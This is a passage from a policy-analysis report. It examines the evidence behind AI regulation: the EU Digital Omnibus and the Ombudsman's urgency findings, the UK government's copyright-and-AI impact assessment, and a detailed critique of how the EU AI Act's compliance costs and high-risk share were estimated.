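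As with the original Act, the legislators also added measures that the Commission had not analysed, including a ban on "nudifier" apps. The law firm A&O Shearman's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) lists the ban among the provisions that first appeared in the final negotiations. In its statement on the deal, reproduced in PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act*, the Parliament instead describes the ban as a key part of its mandate. In either case, the ban was not in the Commission's proposal, so the working document contains no estimate of its effects. EDRi calls the new bans rushed and notes that the AI Act already had a review procedure through which legislators could have considered them.

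The changes for industrial products matter more for the evidence, because officials had expected no effect on safety on the grounds that the Act's scope would stay the same. The final law narrows the definition of a "safety component", which helps to determine whether AI in a product counts as high-risk, and it moves machinery out of the Act's main regime. The Commission must add equivalent requirements to the machinery rules, and these should apply by 2 August 2028. If it does this well, people who work with such machines may be just as safe. But the working document isn't evidence of that, because officials wrote it about a different version of the law.

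### The Ombudsman's three cases

The European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, has found maladministration in how the Commission prepared three sets of proposals without impact assessments. They concerned measures against migrant smuggling in 2023, changes to farm policy in 2024, and the sustainability package of February 2025, specifically companies' duty of due diligence. The Ombudsman calls the 2025 case "the Omnibus case", but the Digital Omnibus on AI was not among the three.

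The Commission had treated all three as urgent. It cited Europe's weakening competitiveness in the sustainability case, the operational needs of the EU police agency Europol in the migration case, and farmers' protests in the third, according to the European Ombudsman's *Recommendation on the European Commission's compliance with 'Better Regulation' rules* (2025). The rules allow exceptions for urgency but do not define it. The Ombudsman concluded that the Commission interpreted urgency so broadly that its political leaders could declare almost anything urgent.

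She also found that the Commission had kept poor records of who granted the exceptions and why, and had not sought a balanced range of views on the farm and sustainability proposals. The Commission gave its own departments less than 24 hours, over a weekend, to comment on the sustainability package. The analysis meant to replace an impact assessment also came late. The complainants said the one on farm policy appeared more than nine months after the proposal. Legislators passed that law in only two months, so even an analysis published within the official three-month limit could have come too late to inform them.

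The Commission replied that its rules on impact assessments are not legally binding and allow exceptions, and that it had objective reasons to hurry. The Ombudsman answered that institutions must apply the rules they set for themselves. Her finding was about procedure, not the merits of the proposals.

The European Ombudsman closed the cases on 23 June 2026 without a further inquiry. In her *Decision on the European Commission's compliance with its 'Better Regulation' rules* (2026), she welcomes the Commission's promised reforms but considers them too vague to judge. One of her doubts arises because the Commission promised to document requests for exceptions that come from its departments, but the requests in these three cases came from senior officials and the political level. She will look at the matter again once the Commission has revised its rules, and in response to any new complaints.

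The finding does not automatically apply to the AI proposal, for which the Commission cited the technical nature of the changes, not urgency, and published its analysis at once. But one argument from the sustainability case is also relevant to the AI Omnibus. The complainants asked how the Commission could rely on an old impact assessment if circumstances had changed enough to require amending the law. The Commission likewise used its 2021 assessment of the AI Act as a basis for its 2025 savings estimates, while arguing that late standards had made compliance costlier than expected. Officials raised the old cost estimates to reflect this but did not reconsider the old assessment's conclusions about benefits in any detail.

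### Urgency and industrial policy

The Commission has also cited urgency to justify proposing industrial policy without an impact assessment. In February 2022 it proposed the European Chips Act, which it expected to mobilise €43 billion of public and private investment in semiconductors by 2030. It said in the explanatory memorandum that the need to act was too urgent to prepare an impact assessment in time. It published the analysis in a staff working document in May.

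Carmakers had stopped production lines because of the chip shortage, but a new chip factory takes years to build, so most of the investment could not have relieved that shortage. A few months of analysis would have delayed the long-term part of the plan very little. Urgency was a stronger reason for skipping a full assessment of the measures to monitor supplies and respond to a crisis, and the Commission could have separated these from the investment plan.

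### Security exemptions and state budgets in the US

In the United States, agencies can sometimes skip steps that produce evidence when a rule concerns national security. The Commerce Department controls exports under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which exempts the department from the usual duty to publish a draft rule and invite comments. Agencies must analyse a rule's effects on small businesses only when that duty applies, so the department doesn't have to do this analysis either.

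The department relied on this exemption in January 2025 for its AI diffusion rule, which restricted exports of advanced chips and of the weights (the learned parameters) of the most capable AI models. It issued the rule as an interim final rule, so companies could comment only after it was complete. In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply with most of the rule, the Trump administration announced plans to rescind it.

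Export controls made for security reasons can still be subject to cost-benefit review. Executive Order 12866, on which the White House bases its reviews, exempts military and foreign affairs rules, but not rules on exports of non-defence goods. A general rule on commercial chips can therefore go to OIRA. If the department instead applies export controls to particular AI models, as it did in 2026, there may be no general rule for OIRA to review.

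The standard financial document for a state bill is a fiscal note or something similar, which estimates only the effect on public budgets. Illinois's law on fiscal notes covers bills that spend state money or change the state's revenue. In California, the appropriations committees look mainly at costs to the state, and in New York, a bill's sponsor attaches a memorandum with a heading for fiscal implications. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, which all regulate developers of the most advanced AI models, went through these legislatures.

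Suppose a state law makes ten developers each spend $5 million a year on safety documents and audits, and the state hires four people at $200,000 each to read the results. The fiscal note would show a cost of $800,000 a year, but it would leave out the developers' $50 million and the benefit of preventing any accidents. The note would still be correct, since its purpose is to show legislators what they have to budget for. But its figure doesn't show whether the law is cheap for companies or good value for the public.

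## Options and baselines: the UK assessment of copyright and AI

Parliament can also force a government to assess its options. In 2025 the two Houses of the UK Parliament disagreed over copyright and AI while passing a data bill, as the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) recounts. They compromised by requiring the government to publish a report and an economic impact assessment, according to Berry and Huang of the law firm Linklaters. Section 135 of the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 required the assessment to cover four options.

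The dispute is about text and data mining (TDM), the use of software to copy and analyse large amounts of material. Developers do this when they train AI models on books, articles and pictures. An exception in UK law lets people do this without permission, but only for non-commercial research. AI developers want a wider exception, while many right holders (the people and firms that own copyright) want developers to ask permission and pay.

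The UK government published its assessment, *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence*, on 18 March 2026. It put no monetary value on any option's costs or benefits and named no preferred option, although the government had named one fifteen months earlier.

### The four options

| Option | Licence for commercial AI training in the UK | New transparency duties | Models trained abroad |
|---|---|---|---|
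| 0: Do nothing | Usually needed | None | No new rules |
| 1: Strengthen copyright | Always needed | Yes | Must comply with UK copyright law to enter the UK market |
| 2: Broad exception | Not needed for works the developer can lawfully access | Few or none | No new rules |
| 3: Exception with opt-out | Needed only if the right holder has opted out | Yes | No new copyright rules, but transparency duties may apply |

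Each option combines several measures, and the combination affects the result. UK law already requires a licence for most commercial training, so the biggest change in Option 1 is the rule for models trained abroad. The worst outcome officials foresee under Option 1 is that developers withdraw leading models from the UK, a risk that comes mainly from this rule and from very strict disclosure duties. Officials assessed moderate transparency duties only in combination with other changes, so readers can't tell what those duties would do on their own.

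Officials also had to decide what counted as a "broad" exception. The consultation had mentioned the United States, Japan and Singapore. Japan's exception does not cover uses that unreasonably prejudice the copyright owner, and American courts are still deciding how far "fair use" covers AI training. Officials found these two hard to assess, so they chose a version close to Singapore's, without such limits. A narrower exception would probably cost right holders less and help developers less.

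The Act allowed the government to assess other options too. It declined, on the grounds that the alternatives needed more work first.

### What changed after 2024

The Intellectual Property Office, the government agency for copyright and patents, had analysed the same four options for the consultation in December 2024. Its *Summary assessment of options* judged them against three objectives: control for right holders, access to data for developers, and transparency. It concluded that doing nothing would probably meet none of these, that Option 1 would fail on access, and that Option 2 would fail on control and transparency. Only Option 3 seemed able to meet all three, and it became the preferred option.

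These objectives made a compromise almost certain to be chosen, because any option that gave one side most of what it wanted would fail the objective written for the other. Option 2 also fared worse because it lacked transparency, although a government could combine a broad exception with disclosure duties.

Only Option 3 got a scorecard of expected effects. Officials rated its overall effect on welfare as "positive" but its monetary effects as "uncertain", and admitted that most of their evidence on business impacts was "anecdotal". An earlier consultation in 2021 had produced almost no figures. Officials also assumed three things on which the two sides disagreed: that right holders' licensing revenue would not fall, that opting out would not be too burdensome, and that developers would get access to more data.

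The assessment gave only one cost total, a vague estimate that set-up would cost "in the order of millions of pounds". Officials counted about 265,000 businesses in the creative industries but had no estimate of the cost per business. At £20 an hour, the total would be £5.3 million if every business spent an hour on opting out, and £42.4 million if each spent an eight-hour day. The official figure is therefore plausible only if opting out is quick or most businesses don't do it.

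The Regulatory Policy Committee reviewed the 2024 analysis. The Committee's *RPC opinions and ratings explained* confirms that the scorecard does not count towards a red or green rating, so even a green rating would not have shown that Option 3 would do more good than harm. The 2026 assessment did not go to the Committee because the Act did not require it. The government says it would write a full assessment if it proposed a law.

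By 2026 officials had far more evidence than in 2024, when the government chose Option 3 as its preference, but they drew weaker conclusions. They called the option's effect on the growth of the creative industries uncertain and said that licensing revenue could rise or fall. Only 3 per cent of consultation responses had supported the option, according to the law firm EM Law (2026), though consultation respondents are not a representative sample. The government dropped Option 3 as its preference, citing strong views, "gaps in evidence" and rapid change in the sector (quoted in Mondaq's *UK government report on copyright and AI concludes more evidence is needed*).

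### One option under two baselines

The 2026 assessment uses two baselines for how the licensing market might develop if the UK changes nothing. In the limited-market baseline, developers keep training abroad on works freely available online, and few pay UK right holders for them. In the expanding-market baseline, developers pay for more of these works, because foreign courts or legislators require it or because websites get better at blocking the programs that collect data.

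In the limited market, Option 2, the broad exception, takes little from right holders because most developers were not paying them for freely available works. It also does little to attract large developers, who can already train in more permissive countries. It mainly benefits UK firms that cannot easily move their training abroad, such as small companies that adapt existing models.

In the expanding market, right holders lose much more, because the exception removes income they would otherwise have received. The AI sector also gains more, because the UK becomes a more attractive place to train models if other countries demand licences and the UK does not. Officials don't say whether the losses or the gains grow faster.

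A rough break-even calculation shows how much this could matter. Officials count about 14 major licensing deals in 2024 with content companies whose parent is based in the UK. The 2024 document cites a press report that OpenAI's deals with news publishers reach up to $5 million (about £3.8 million) a year. At that value, the 14 deals would bring in about £53 million a year. The UK AI sector added £11.8 billion to the economy in 2024, so an exception that eliminated all 14 deals would break even if it raised the sector's output by just under half a per cent. If the licensing market were ten times as large, the sector would have to grow by an extra 4.5 per cent for the exception to break even.

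This calculation is only an illustration. Many of the deals cover private or paywalled material, which developers would still need a licence to use. The calculation also leaves out any fall in investment in new creative work, and some of the AI sector's gains would go to foreign owners. But it uses only a few published figures and gives legislators something specific to debate.

Option 1, which would require licences under UK law, would have less effect in the expanding market than in the limited one, because developers everywhere would already be buying more licences. Option 2 would have more effect, so the choice of baseline could change how the options rank. Officials did not estimate how likely either market is.

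### The surveys behind the assessment

The most useful official figures come from an Office for National Statistics survey, in which about 3 per cent of businesses said that regulation was a barrier to adopting AI. Of those, 37 per cent named copyright risk, which is about 1 per cent of all businesses. In a survey by the government's technology department, 28 per cent of businesses said that regulation prevented them from adopting AI. If 37 per cent of those also had copyright in mind, the share would be about 10 per cent. The surveys asked different questions, and there is no evidence that the 37 per cent applies to the second, but the gap is too wide to treat the 1 per cent figure as conclusive.

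The 1 per cent figure also describes users of AI, and a firm that buys a ready-made chatbot has little reason to think about copyright, even if the law has affected which products are on sale. The evidence on developers is thinner. Officials cite a survey by ACT, a trade body for small technology firms, in which nearly 60 per cent of EU and UK developers reported delayed launches, but they add that copyright may not be the reason. They also report that the UK's share of notable AI models fell from about 11 per cent in 2010–14 to 3 per cent in 2020–24 and to zero in 2025. UK copyright law did not become stricter in that time, and the research exception dates from 2014. The law may have mattered more as models came to need more data, but officials point out that computing power and energy also became more important.

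Microsoft commissioned the consultancy Public First to survey businesses about text and data mining. The government's assessment reports the survey's finding that 19 per cent use specialised tools for it, and correctly describes this as a share of the firms surveyed. Public First equates the figure with over 1 million UK businesses, which doesn't fit its own results. The general sample of 526 had roughly equal numbers of micro, small, medium-sized and large firms, and the rates for the last three were 13, 26 and 35 per cent. For the four groups to average 19 per cent, the rate among micro firms must be about 2 per cent. Most UK businesses are micro firms, so the national rate would be far below 19 per cent. The survey also excluded businesses without employees, which make up most UK businesses.

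Officials also quote Public First's finding that 39 per cent of TDM users see legal risks as a barrier to using more AI. If this figure comes from the general sample, where the 19 per cent of firms that use TDM number about 100, it rests on about 40 answers. The government notes that it is unclear how many of these firms meant copyright.

Creators' organisations supplied surveys too. In one by the Independent Society of Musicians, 99 per cent of creators said that developers had scraped their work without consent. In another, by an organisation that manages artists' rights, only 22 per cent had identified their work as training material and 63 per cent were unsure. The second result is easier to believe, because most developers don't disclose what they train on, which the government itself lists as a market failure. The Institute for the Future of Work is more careful when it describes two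 other reports, saying they found that most creatives *believe* developers have scraped their work. Such surveys are good evidence of distrust, but not of how much work developers took or what it was worth.

Training data is a small cost in the baseline partly because developers take so much of it without paying. Officials compare worldwide sales of AI training data (£2.2 billion) with worldwide investment in AI (£197 billion) and conclude that, at about 1 per cent, data is not a major cost. Under Option 1, developers would have to license all the data they use, and the share could be much higher. Officials do mention that costs to users might then rise.

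### The dispute over industry models

Eight days before the government published its assessment, three publishing organisations released a review of three economic studies that favour a broad exception. The consultancy Oliver & Ohlbaum wrote the review for the News Media Association, the Publishers Association and Publishers' Licensing Services. The studies came from Public First, the think tank Centre for British Progress, and the consultancy Europe Economics, which wrote its study for the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade body.

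According to the News Media Association's *Big Tech ‘Fantasy Economics’ Fails To Demonstrate Weakening UK Copyright Law Will ...* (2026), Oliver & Ohlbaum found that none of the studies demonstrates a net gain for the UK economy. The studies leave out losses to the creative industries and the growing market for licences, and they treat copyright as the main obstacle to AI growth, when skills, computing power and energy may matter more. Oliver & Ohlbaum also assessed the studies against the Green Book, the Treasury's guide to appraising policies.

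CCIA replied the same day, defending all three studies. In *Oliver & Ohlbaum’s attack on UK AI sector research* (2026), its UK director argues that the Green Book is for governments assessing a whole policy, while these studies estimate specific effects that a government could use in its own assessment. This is a fair defence of a narrow study, but not of one that goes on to recommend a policy for the whole economy, as Public First's does.

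Public First estimates that AI could add £510 billion a year to UK GDP by 2035 with a broad exception and £290 billion if developers need licences for everything. Even the lower figure is well above the £55–140 billion for 2030 that the government derives from OECD research. Public First acknowledges that it did not model right holders' extra licensing income, but considers it unlikely to make up for the £220 billion difference.

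The model also has no scenario for current law. The strictest of its four scenarios delays new AI models in the UK and restricts everyday uses, such as uploading a document for a chatbot to analyse. Current law requires a licence for commercial training, but that alone does not cause these delays for British businesses. The £220 billion is therefore the difference between the two most extreme scenarios, and it can't be used to estimate what the UK would gain by introducing an exception today.

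Europe Economics' *Estimating the impact on investment of a commercial TDM exception* (2025) compares investment with and without an exception, but assumes much of its result. The consultancy expected the UK to attract 2 per cent of global AI investment in 2025, or $6.4 billion, of which $4.3 billion depended on TDM. It assumed that this TDM-dependent investment would be only $1.9–3.2 billion without an exception. The difference of $1.1–2.4 billion, divided by the $6.4 billion, gives the "17–38 per cent" of AI investment that the UK could lose.

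The assumption that this investment would stagnate or fall came partly from a poll of 500 developers, investors and others in the UK AI sector. Two-thirds said that projects would have to take place abroad if other countries protected text and data mining and the UK did not. The respondents know the industry, but many would benefit from a copyright exception, which gave them a reason to predict that firms would leave. The UK went through 2025 without a commercial exception, so researchers could now compare the forecast with what firms invested.

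Each side of the licensing debate has in effect chosen one of the government's baselines. CCIA argues that an exception would not harm the market, because developers can already do the same training abroad without a licence. That is true under the limited-market baseline. The publishers argue that licensing is growing fast. The trade association STM's *UK Publishers Association publishes comprehensive account of AI content licensing* reports that the number of publishers selling AI licences should almost double in a year. This supports the expanding-market baseline, though the figures come from the sellers.

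CCIA also points out that every deal in the review involves at least one American organisation, and that American developers can rely on fair use. This shows that licences can coexist with a permissive law. But fair use is still before the courts, and some developers may be paying for licences to avoid a lawsuit, a motive that a settled exception would remove.

The publishers' review found real gaps in the industry studies but gave no alternative figures. Later industry-funded work is more explicit about the trade-off between developers' access to data and owners' income. Biga (2026), in *The Battle for Data*, a policy brief that Meta paid for, accepts that no set of rules maximises both.

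The government used all this research cautiously. It took survey results from Public First and Europe Economics, noted that CCIA's members largely support an exception, and left out both headline estimates.

### Whether the government should have given figures

The law firm DLA Piper (2026) describes the government's approach as balanced and cautious. Simmons & Simmons' *A masterclass in can-kicking* takes the opposite view. The government was right not to give a single net figure for each option, because that figure would have depended on how a young market develops, on foreign court cases and on how many right holders opt out. In the 2024 assessment, officials had already made the mistake of giving a confident verdict without the evidence for it.

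Even without a single figure, officials could have published ranges for each baseline or break-even calculations like the one above. The European Parliament's *The economics of copyright and AI* (2025) includes a model with estimates of the costs of opting in, opting out and running a licensing system, and examines when the best policy changes. Its results may not apply to the UK, but they show that economists can attempt the comparison.

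The government's culture department also hired a consultancy in 2025 to estimate the costs and benefits of the same options up to 2035, according to Towse's *Cost Benefit Analysis, copyright law and AI*. Towse, an economist who had a minor role in the work, reports that the department has not published the study and considers it sensitive. In broad terms, the study found that stronger copyright protection means slower economic growth, because AI is projected to grow faster than the creative industries.

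Towse doubts that this is a sound basis for copyright policy, since data on the AI sector cover only a few years. The government's own projection for the sector starts from £11.8 billion in 2024 and assumes growth of 10 to 40 per cent a year, a range based on earlier technologies such as railways and mobile phones. This gives anything from £21 billion to £89 billion in 2030. The result of a cost-benefit analysis with inputs like these depends mostly on the growth rate chosen. That is a good reason not to base a decision on the study, but Parliament could have read it with the same warnings, so it is a weak reason for withholding it.

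Section 135 required an assessment of the economic impact of each option, but not a ranking or monetary estimates, so the government probably met its legal duty. According to the assessment, Option 2 would help the AI sector most and was the most likely to harm the creative industries. It gave no estimate, even a rough one, of the size of either effect, so legislators could not weigh one against the other.

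The government plans to collect more evidence on licensing and on how copyright affects developers. Waiting for that evidence makes sense if the government collects it quickly. The chair of the culture committee noted in a letter of 13 October (House of Commons, *AI and copyright*, 2026) that the government had still not set out what regulatory action it intended to take, and asked which minister was responsible.

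## Estimating what the EU AI Act costs firms

The European Commission estimated what the AI Act would cost firms when it proposed the law in 2021, whereas the UK government declined in 2026 to put monetary values on its copyright options. The Commission expected providers, the firms that develop AI systems or sell them under their own name, to spend about €6,000 to €7,000 on each high-risk system. Some would pay another €3,000 to €7,500 for outside verification. Across the EU, it expected compliance to cost €100 million to €500 million a year by 2025.

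The Act's main requirements apply to high-risk systems, which are defined by their use or the product they are part of, such as software that screens job applicants. Most AI systems are not in this category.

The European Commission paid CEPS, a Brussels think tank, and the consultancies ICF and Wavestone for a support study, then adapted the results in its *Impact Assessment* (2021). Together, the two documents supply most of the sources that the Regulatory Scrutiny Board had found missing from the draft. They also show how the study's cost of €29,277 per system became €6,000 to €7,000 in the official assessment.

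### A model system at €170,000

Nobody had counted the AI systems in the EU, so the consultants started from total spending on AI:

Total cost = (EU spending on AI ÷ price of one system) × compliance cost per system

The estimate uses a price of €170,000 ($200,000) for one AI system. This figure is based on the websites of a marketing agency and two software developers, which quoted between $6,000 and $300,000 for custom AI. The calculation counts a €340,000 system as two systems.

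The estimate depends on the assumed price of an AI system, though the consultants thought the exact price hardly mattered. They had asked experts to judge the compliance cost as a share of the price, and assumed the experts would have given the same share for a cheaper or more expensive system. But they took the working hours from standard German government tables, which set a time for each activity based on its difficulty, regardless of the product's price. If the average system cost €85,000, half the assumed price, and compliance took the same hours, the share would double, and so would the total for the EU.

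The hours cover the five duties that the Commission had suggested in a 2020 discussion paper. The proposed Act had a longer list, as Pellegrino, Mancini and colleagues (2022) show by comparing the two in *The AI Act*. The longer list includes a risk management system, for which the consultants had no separate item.

| Duty | Hours | Labour at €32 an hour | Other costs | Total | Counted by the Commission for providers |
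|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | 86.3 | €2,763 | – | €2,763 | Yes |
| Documents and records | 37.2 | €1,190 | €3,200 | €4,390 | Yes |
| Information for users | 113.3 | €3,627 | – | €3,627 | Yes |
| Human oversight | 27.0 | €864 | €6,900 | €7,764 | No |
| Robustness and accuracy | 79.2 | €2,533 | €8,200 | €10,733 | No |
| All five | 343.0 | €10,977 | €18,300 | €29,277 | €10,780 |

The "17 per cent" that both supporters and critics of the Act have quoted comes from dividing the total of €29,277 by €170,000, which gives 17.2 per cent. It applies only to a firm that does not already meet any of the requirements.

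Less than 40 per cent of that cost comes from the table of hours. Most of the rest is €12,800 for a fifth of an employee's time, split between a data officer and a data scientist. The consultants also included €5,000 for security testing. They estimated that a penetration test (a simulated attack) costs €5,000 to €10,000. They also priced 30 hours of outside security experts at €200 an hour, which comes to €6,000, but recorded it as €5,000. They listed extra training data as a likely expense but did not price it under that duty.

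The hourly wage of €32 is the EU average for the information and communication sector. Most experts at a workshop in October 2020 found it too low for AI specialists. The consultants kept the average, replying that the objectors worked in richer countries. Voss, a member of the European Parliament, raised the objection again in *Request to review the Impact Assessment of the AI Act* (2022). At €50 an hour, the cost per system would be about €42,700, or 25 per cent of the system's price. The average could still be right for the EU as a whole, but only if AI developers earn about as much as other people in the sector and are spread across the EU in the same way.

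The consultants then subtracted the business-as-usual factor, the share of the required work that firms already did. They had no data on what AI developers already did, so they ranked 17 sectors by how heavily they used data, assumed that the top sector (IT) already did 50 per cent of the required work, and gave the others proportionally smaller shares. Transport, for example, got 5.6 per cent.

On average, this lowered the cost by only 9 per cent. The consultants then assumed that other sectors would catch up with IT after the Act took effect, which raised the deduction to 36 per cent by 2025. But a firm that learns to comply because of the Act isn't doing so as part of its usual business. Practice may well make compliance cheaper, and an estimate can allow for that, but the consultants had no evidence of how much cheaper. With the 9 per cent deduction alone, their upper estimate for the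 EU in 2025 would be about €1 billion instead of €726 million.

The consultants left out legal advice because the need for it varies so much between firms. Companies told them it was an important cost and quoted €250 to €1,600 an hour. At those rates, twenty hours would cost €5,000 to €32,000, and the upper figure would more than double the cost of the system. The consultants also left out the income that firms lose while they wait for certification. They mostly ignored the one-off costs of adapting to the law, which they considered "almost futile" to estimate before the requirements were clear.

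### The cost of a quality management system

The Act also requires providers of high-risk systems to have a quality management system, a set of written procedures for designing, testing and correcting products. In a separate calculation, the consultants estimated that a firm with 100 employees and no such system would pay €193,000 to €330,000 to set one up and bring one AI product to market, and then €71,400 a year.

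These figures come from two interviews with Koen Cobbaert, an expert on health software at Philips, about the costs of certifying medical devices. When the consultants showed his numbers to a workshop, six of the 11 people who answered thought they were the most realistic. This is weak evidence, although Cobbaert knew a comparable regime well.

The quality management system accounts for only about €80,000 to €160,000 of the upfront cost. The rest is for outside audits, an information security system, training and paperwork. Most of the annual cost is the €62,400 salary of one full-time employee who keeps the system up to date.

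A firm that already has a quality management system would pay €118,000 to €175,000 to upgrade it and certify one product. The consultants estimated the same annual cost of €71,400 for such firms, although they wrote that the employee's work would be part of these firms' normal practice. By that reasoning, the law would add only the €9,000 annual audit.

The Center for Data Innovation, an American think tank that opposed the Act, warned that a small business could face costs of up to €400,000 for one high-risk product. A Commission official told Tech Monitor that this was false. CEPS's *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021) objected that the Center's figure differed from the study's, and suggested that the Center had probably added the €330,000 and the €71,400 together.

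The study does contain that sum, however. It gives a range of €264,400 to €401,450 for a firm with 100 employees in the first year. The Center mistakenly applied the top of that range to firms with up to 50 employees, for which the consultants estimated €216,000 to €319,000. Voss later wrote that a quality management system costs "at least" €400,000, treating the consultants' highest figure as a minimum. He calculated that this would take 40 per cent of an average small or medium-sized firm's annual profit.

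### What the Commission left out

The European Commission counted only three of the five duties as costs for providers: training data, documentation, and information for users. These costs add up to €10,780, which officials rounded to €10,000.

They excluded robustness and accuracy because a firm has to make sure its product works even without the law. That reasoning is convincing for basic accuracy tests. But the consultants had also included tests against deliberate attacks under this heading, and a firm might well skip those if the law did not require them.

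Officials then deducted about another third for other work that firms would do anyway, which gave the final €6,000 to €7,000. This corresponds to the consultants' 36 per cent deduction, which applied to all five duties, including robustness and accuracy. That duty alone makes up 37 per cent of the €29,277, so officials seem to have subtracted much of the same work twice. The cost would have been €10,780 if they had excluded robustness and accuracy but made no further deduction, or about €13,700 if they had kept that duty and applied the 36 per cent deduction.

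The total for the EU excludes human oversight because the user of the system, not the provider, usually pays for it. The estimated cost is €5,000 to €8,000 a year for each user where oversight is needed, and it could easily be the largest cost. If 50 employers use the same recruitment software and each spends €5,000 a year on oversight, they spend €250,000 between them, while the provider spends €6,000 to €7,000. Some of those employers would have had someone check the software's decisions anyway, so the law would not be responsible for the full amount. Neither document estimates how many users a typical high-risk system has.

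The largest omitted cost for an individual firm is that of a quality management system. Officials reasoned that companies whose products already need certification by an outside body have one. They assumed the same of companies selling remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in public places, because they thought customers would not risk their reputation on an unchecked system. Commission staff also defended the omission in ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021), saying that most companies making AI systems already had quality management systems and that including the cost would be "misleading".

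The official reasoning may hold for a maker of medical scanners, but it covers only products that an outside body checks. The Act requires a quality management system from every provider of a high-risk system. Most providers of recruitment, credit-scoring or education software check their own compliance, and the assessment gives no reason to think they already have a quality management system. The consultants had reported that small firms seemed less likely to have one and might stay out of the market because of the upfront cost.

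These providers would at least avoid the outside audits. Excluding the audits, the information security system and the product documents, the consultants' figures come to about €85,000 to €165,000 for a firm with 100 employees. In 2025 the Commission assumed that about 7,425 companies provide high-risk systems. If a fifth of them had to set up a quality management system at that price, they would together spend €126 million to €245 million initially, and €93 million a year on staff to maintain the systems. The true share could be higher or lower, and many of the firms have fewer than 100 employees, but even under this modest assumption the systems would add a sum comparable to the official total.

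For verification, officials used Cobbaert's figure of €3,000 to €7,500 for an outside body's review of one product's documents, rather than the consultants' estimate of €16,800 to €23,000 for a full examination of one product. This choice is easier to defend, since the interviewees had explained that certifiers hardly ever examine software in that way. Officials expected verification to cost around €100 million a year in total.

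In *What costs should we expect from the EU's AI Act?*, Haataja and Bryson noticed in 2021 that the Commission had excluded some of its consultants' cost categories. They recommended treating the consultants' study and the official assessment as separate sources, but many people did not. The 17 per cent and €400,000 figures both come from the study, and the Commission adopted neither.

### From one system to the whole EU

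The consultants took their spending figures from two market research firms and assumed that the EU accounts for 22 per cent of the world market. This gave €32 billion or €66 billion for 2025, depending on the firm. The figures for 2020, when the consultants did most of their work, were proportionally further apart, at €3.5 billion and €10.7 billion, so the two firms were clearly not measuring the same thing.

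At €170,000 each, €66 billion pays for about 390,000 systems a year. This is probably an overestimate, because AI spending includes payments from different customers for the same product. The consultants assumed that sales only just cover development costs, so their method counts a product with high sales as many separate systems, each with its own compliance costs.

Another simplification has the opposite effect, lowering the total. The consultants called the €29,277 an annual cost but multiplied it only by each year's new spending. If a provider has to keep records and answer questions about a system for five years, the total should also include systems from earlier years.

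The European Commission used the higher spending figure, rounded to €65 billion. It put compliance at 4 to 5 per cent of a system's price, although €6,000 to €7,000 is only 3.5 to 4.1 per cent of €170,000. Its calculation for 2025 was then:

€65 billion × 4 to 5 per cent ≈ €3 billion if the law covered all AI systems

€3 billion × 5 to 15 per cent = €150 million to €450 million for high-risk systems

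Officials widened this range to €100–500 million and called it a maximum, arguing that firms with high-risk products would be more careful than average anyway. But a maximum should include all the costs, and this one leaves out legal advice, new quality management systems and users' spending on oversight. The consultants' own total for the same year was €347–726 million, and adding certification raised the upper end to about €1.5 billion.

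### How many systems are high-risk

The consultants assumed that 10 per cent of AI systems were high-risk. They gave no source and admitted that the actual share was unknown. The Commission's range of 5 to 15 per cent has the same midpoint. Officials justified the range by saying that the high-risk category was for exceptional circumstances, and noted that legislators had not yet decided which systems it would cover. CEPS later defended the 10 per cent as consistent with the Commission's range, but neither figure came from classifying actual systems, so their agreement isn't evidence for either.

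Voss pointed out that the sectors with high-risk uses make up as much as 35 per cent of the European economy. This is not a good estimate either, because the Act covers only particular uses within a sector, as CEPS had already explained in reply to the Center for Data Innovation. In education, it covers software that assesses students or decides on admissions, but not software that plans the timetable.

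The first serious test came from appliedAI, a German organisation that helps companies adopt AI. Its *AI Act: Risk Classification of AI Systems from a Practical Perspective* (2023) assessed 106 systems individually, using the Commission, Parliament and Council drafts of the law. It classified 18 per cent as high-risk and 42 per cent as low-risk, but could not classify the remaining 40 per cent. The high-risk share of this sample could therefore be anything from 18 to 58 per cent.

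Even the lowest of these figures is above the Commission's range. A random sample of 106 systems would be very unlikely to produce 18 per cent if the true share were 5 per cent, but these systems were not chosen at random. According to the appliedAI Institute for Europe's *Risk Classification Database* (2024), they came from a library of examples that grew out of a project with Germany's economics ministry. The database has since grown to 641 systems, and the institute warns on its web page that most of them are industrial and that Germany and the EU are overrepresented. It adds that some classifications were unclear because too little was known about the system, so vague drafting does not account for all of the 40 per cent.

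The 2023 exercise also predates an exemption in the final Act for systems that belong to a high-risk area but do not pose a significant risk. Applying the exemption would lower the share, as would the 2026 amendments on machinery and safety components.

The appliedAI Institute for Europe's *Risky Business or Safe Bets?*, a later study funded by the Bavarian digital ministry, looked at companies instead of systems. It classified 628 German AI startups using a language model and manual checks. It reached a conclusion for 559 of them and counted 142 of those, or 25.4 per cent, as high-risk. The high-risk share of all 628 would be 23 per cent if none of the 69 unclear startups were high-risk, and 34 per cent if all of them were.

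The researchers classified each startup by its riskiest use of AI. A company with one high-risk product and four harmless ones counts as high-risk, so the share of systems that are high-risk must be lower than the share of companies, unless almost every startup has only one product. The study is therefore better evidence of how many startups the Act affects than of whether 5 to 15 per cent of systems are high-risk.

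The Commission's formula requires the share of spending that goes to high-risk systems, which none of these studies measured. If high-risk systems, such as those in medical devices, cost more than average to develop, they account for a larger share of spending than of systems.

The total cost rises in proportion to the share. The table applies different shares to the Commission's total for all AI systems (€3 billion) and to the consultants' total after their 36 per cent deduction (€3.5 billion to €7.3 billion). The table excludes certification costs.

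| High-risk share | Origin of the share | With the Commission's costs | With the consultants' costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Commission, lower end | €150 million | €174–363 million |
| 10% | Consultants | €300 million | €347–726 million |
| 15% | Commission, upper end | €450 million | €521 million–€1.1 billion |
| 18% | appliedAI, clear cases only | €540 million | €625 million–€1.3 billion |
| 25.4% | Startup study | €762 million | €882 million–€1.8 billion |
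| 58% | appliedAI, all unclear cases added | €1.7 billion | €2.0–4.2 billion |

With a share of 18 per cent, the Commission's total would be only slightly above its published range, so the share alone does not discredit the estimate. The choice between the Commission's and the consultants' costs matters about as much as the share. Errors in both would matter most, because with the consultants' costs and a share of 25.4 per cent, the total could be almost four times the Commission's upper figure.

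A higher share of high-risk systems would weaken the Commission's claim that the vast majority of small firms would not be affected at all. It would not make the Act a worse law, because the safeguards might also protect more people.

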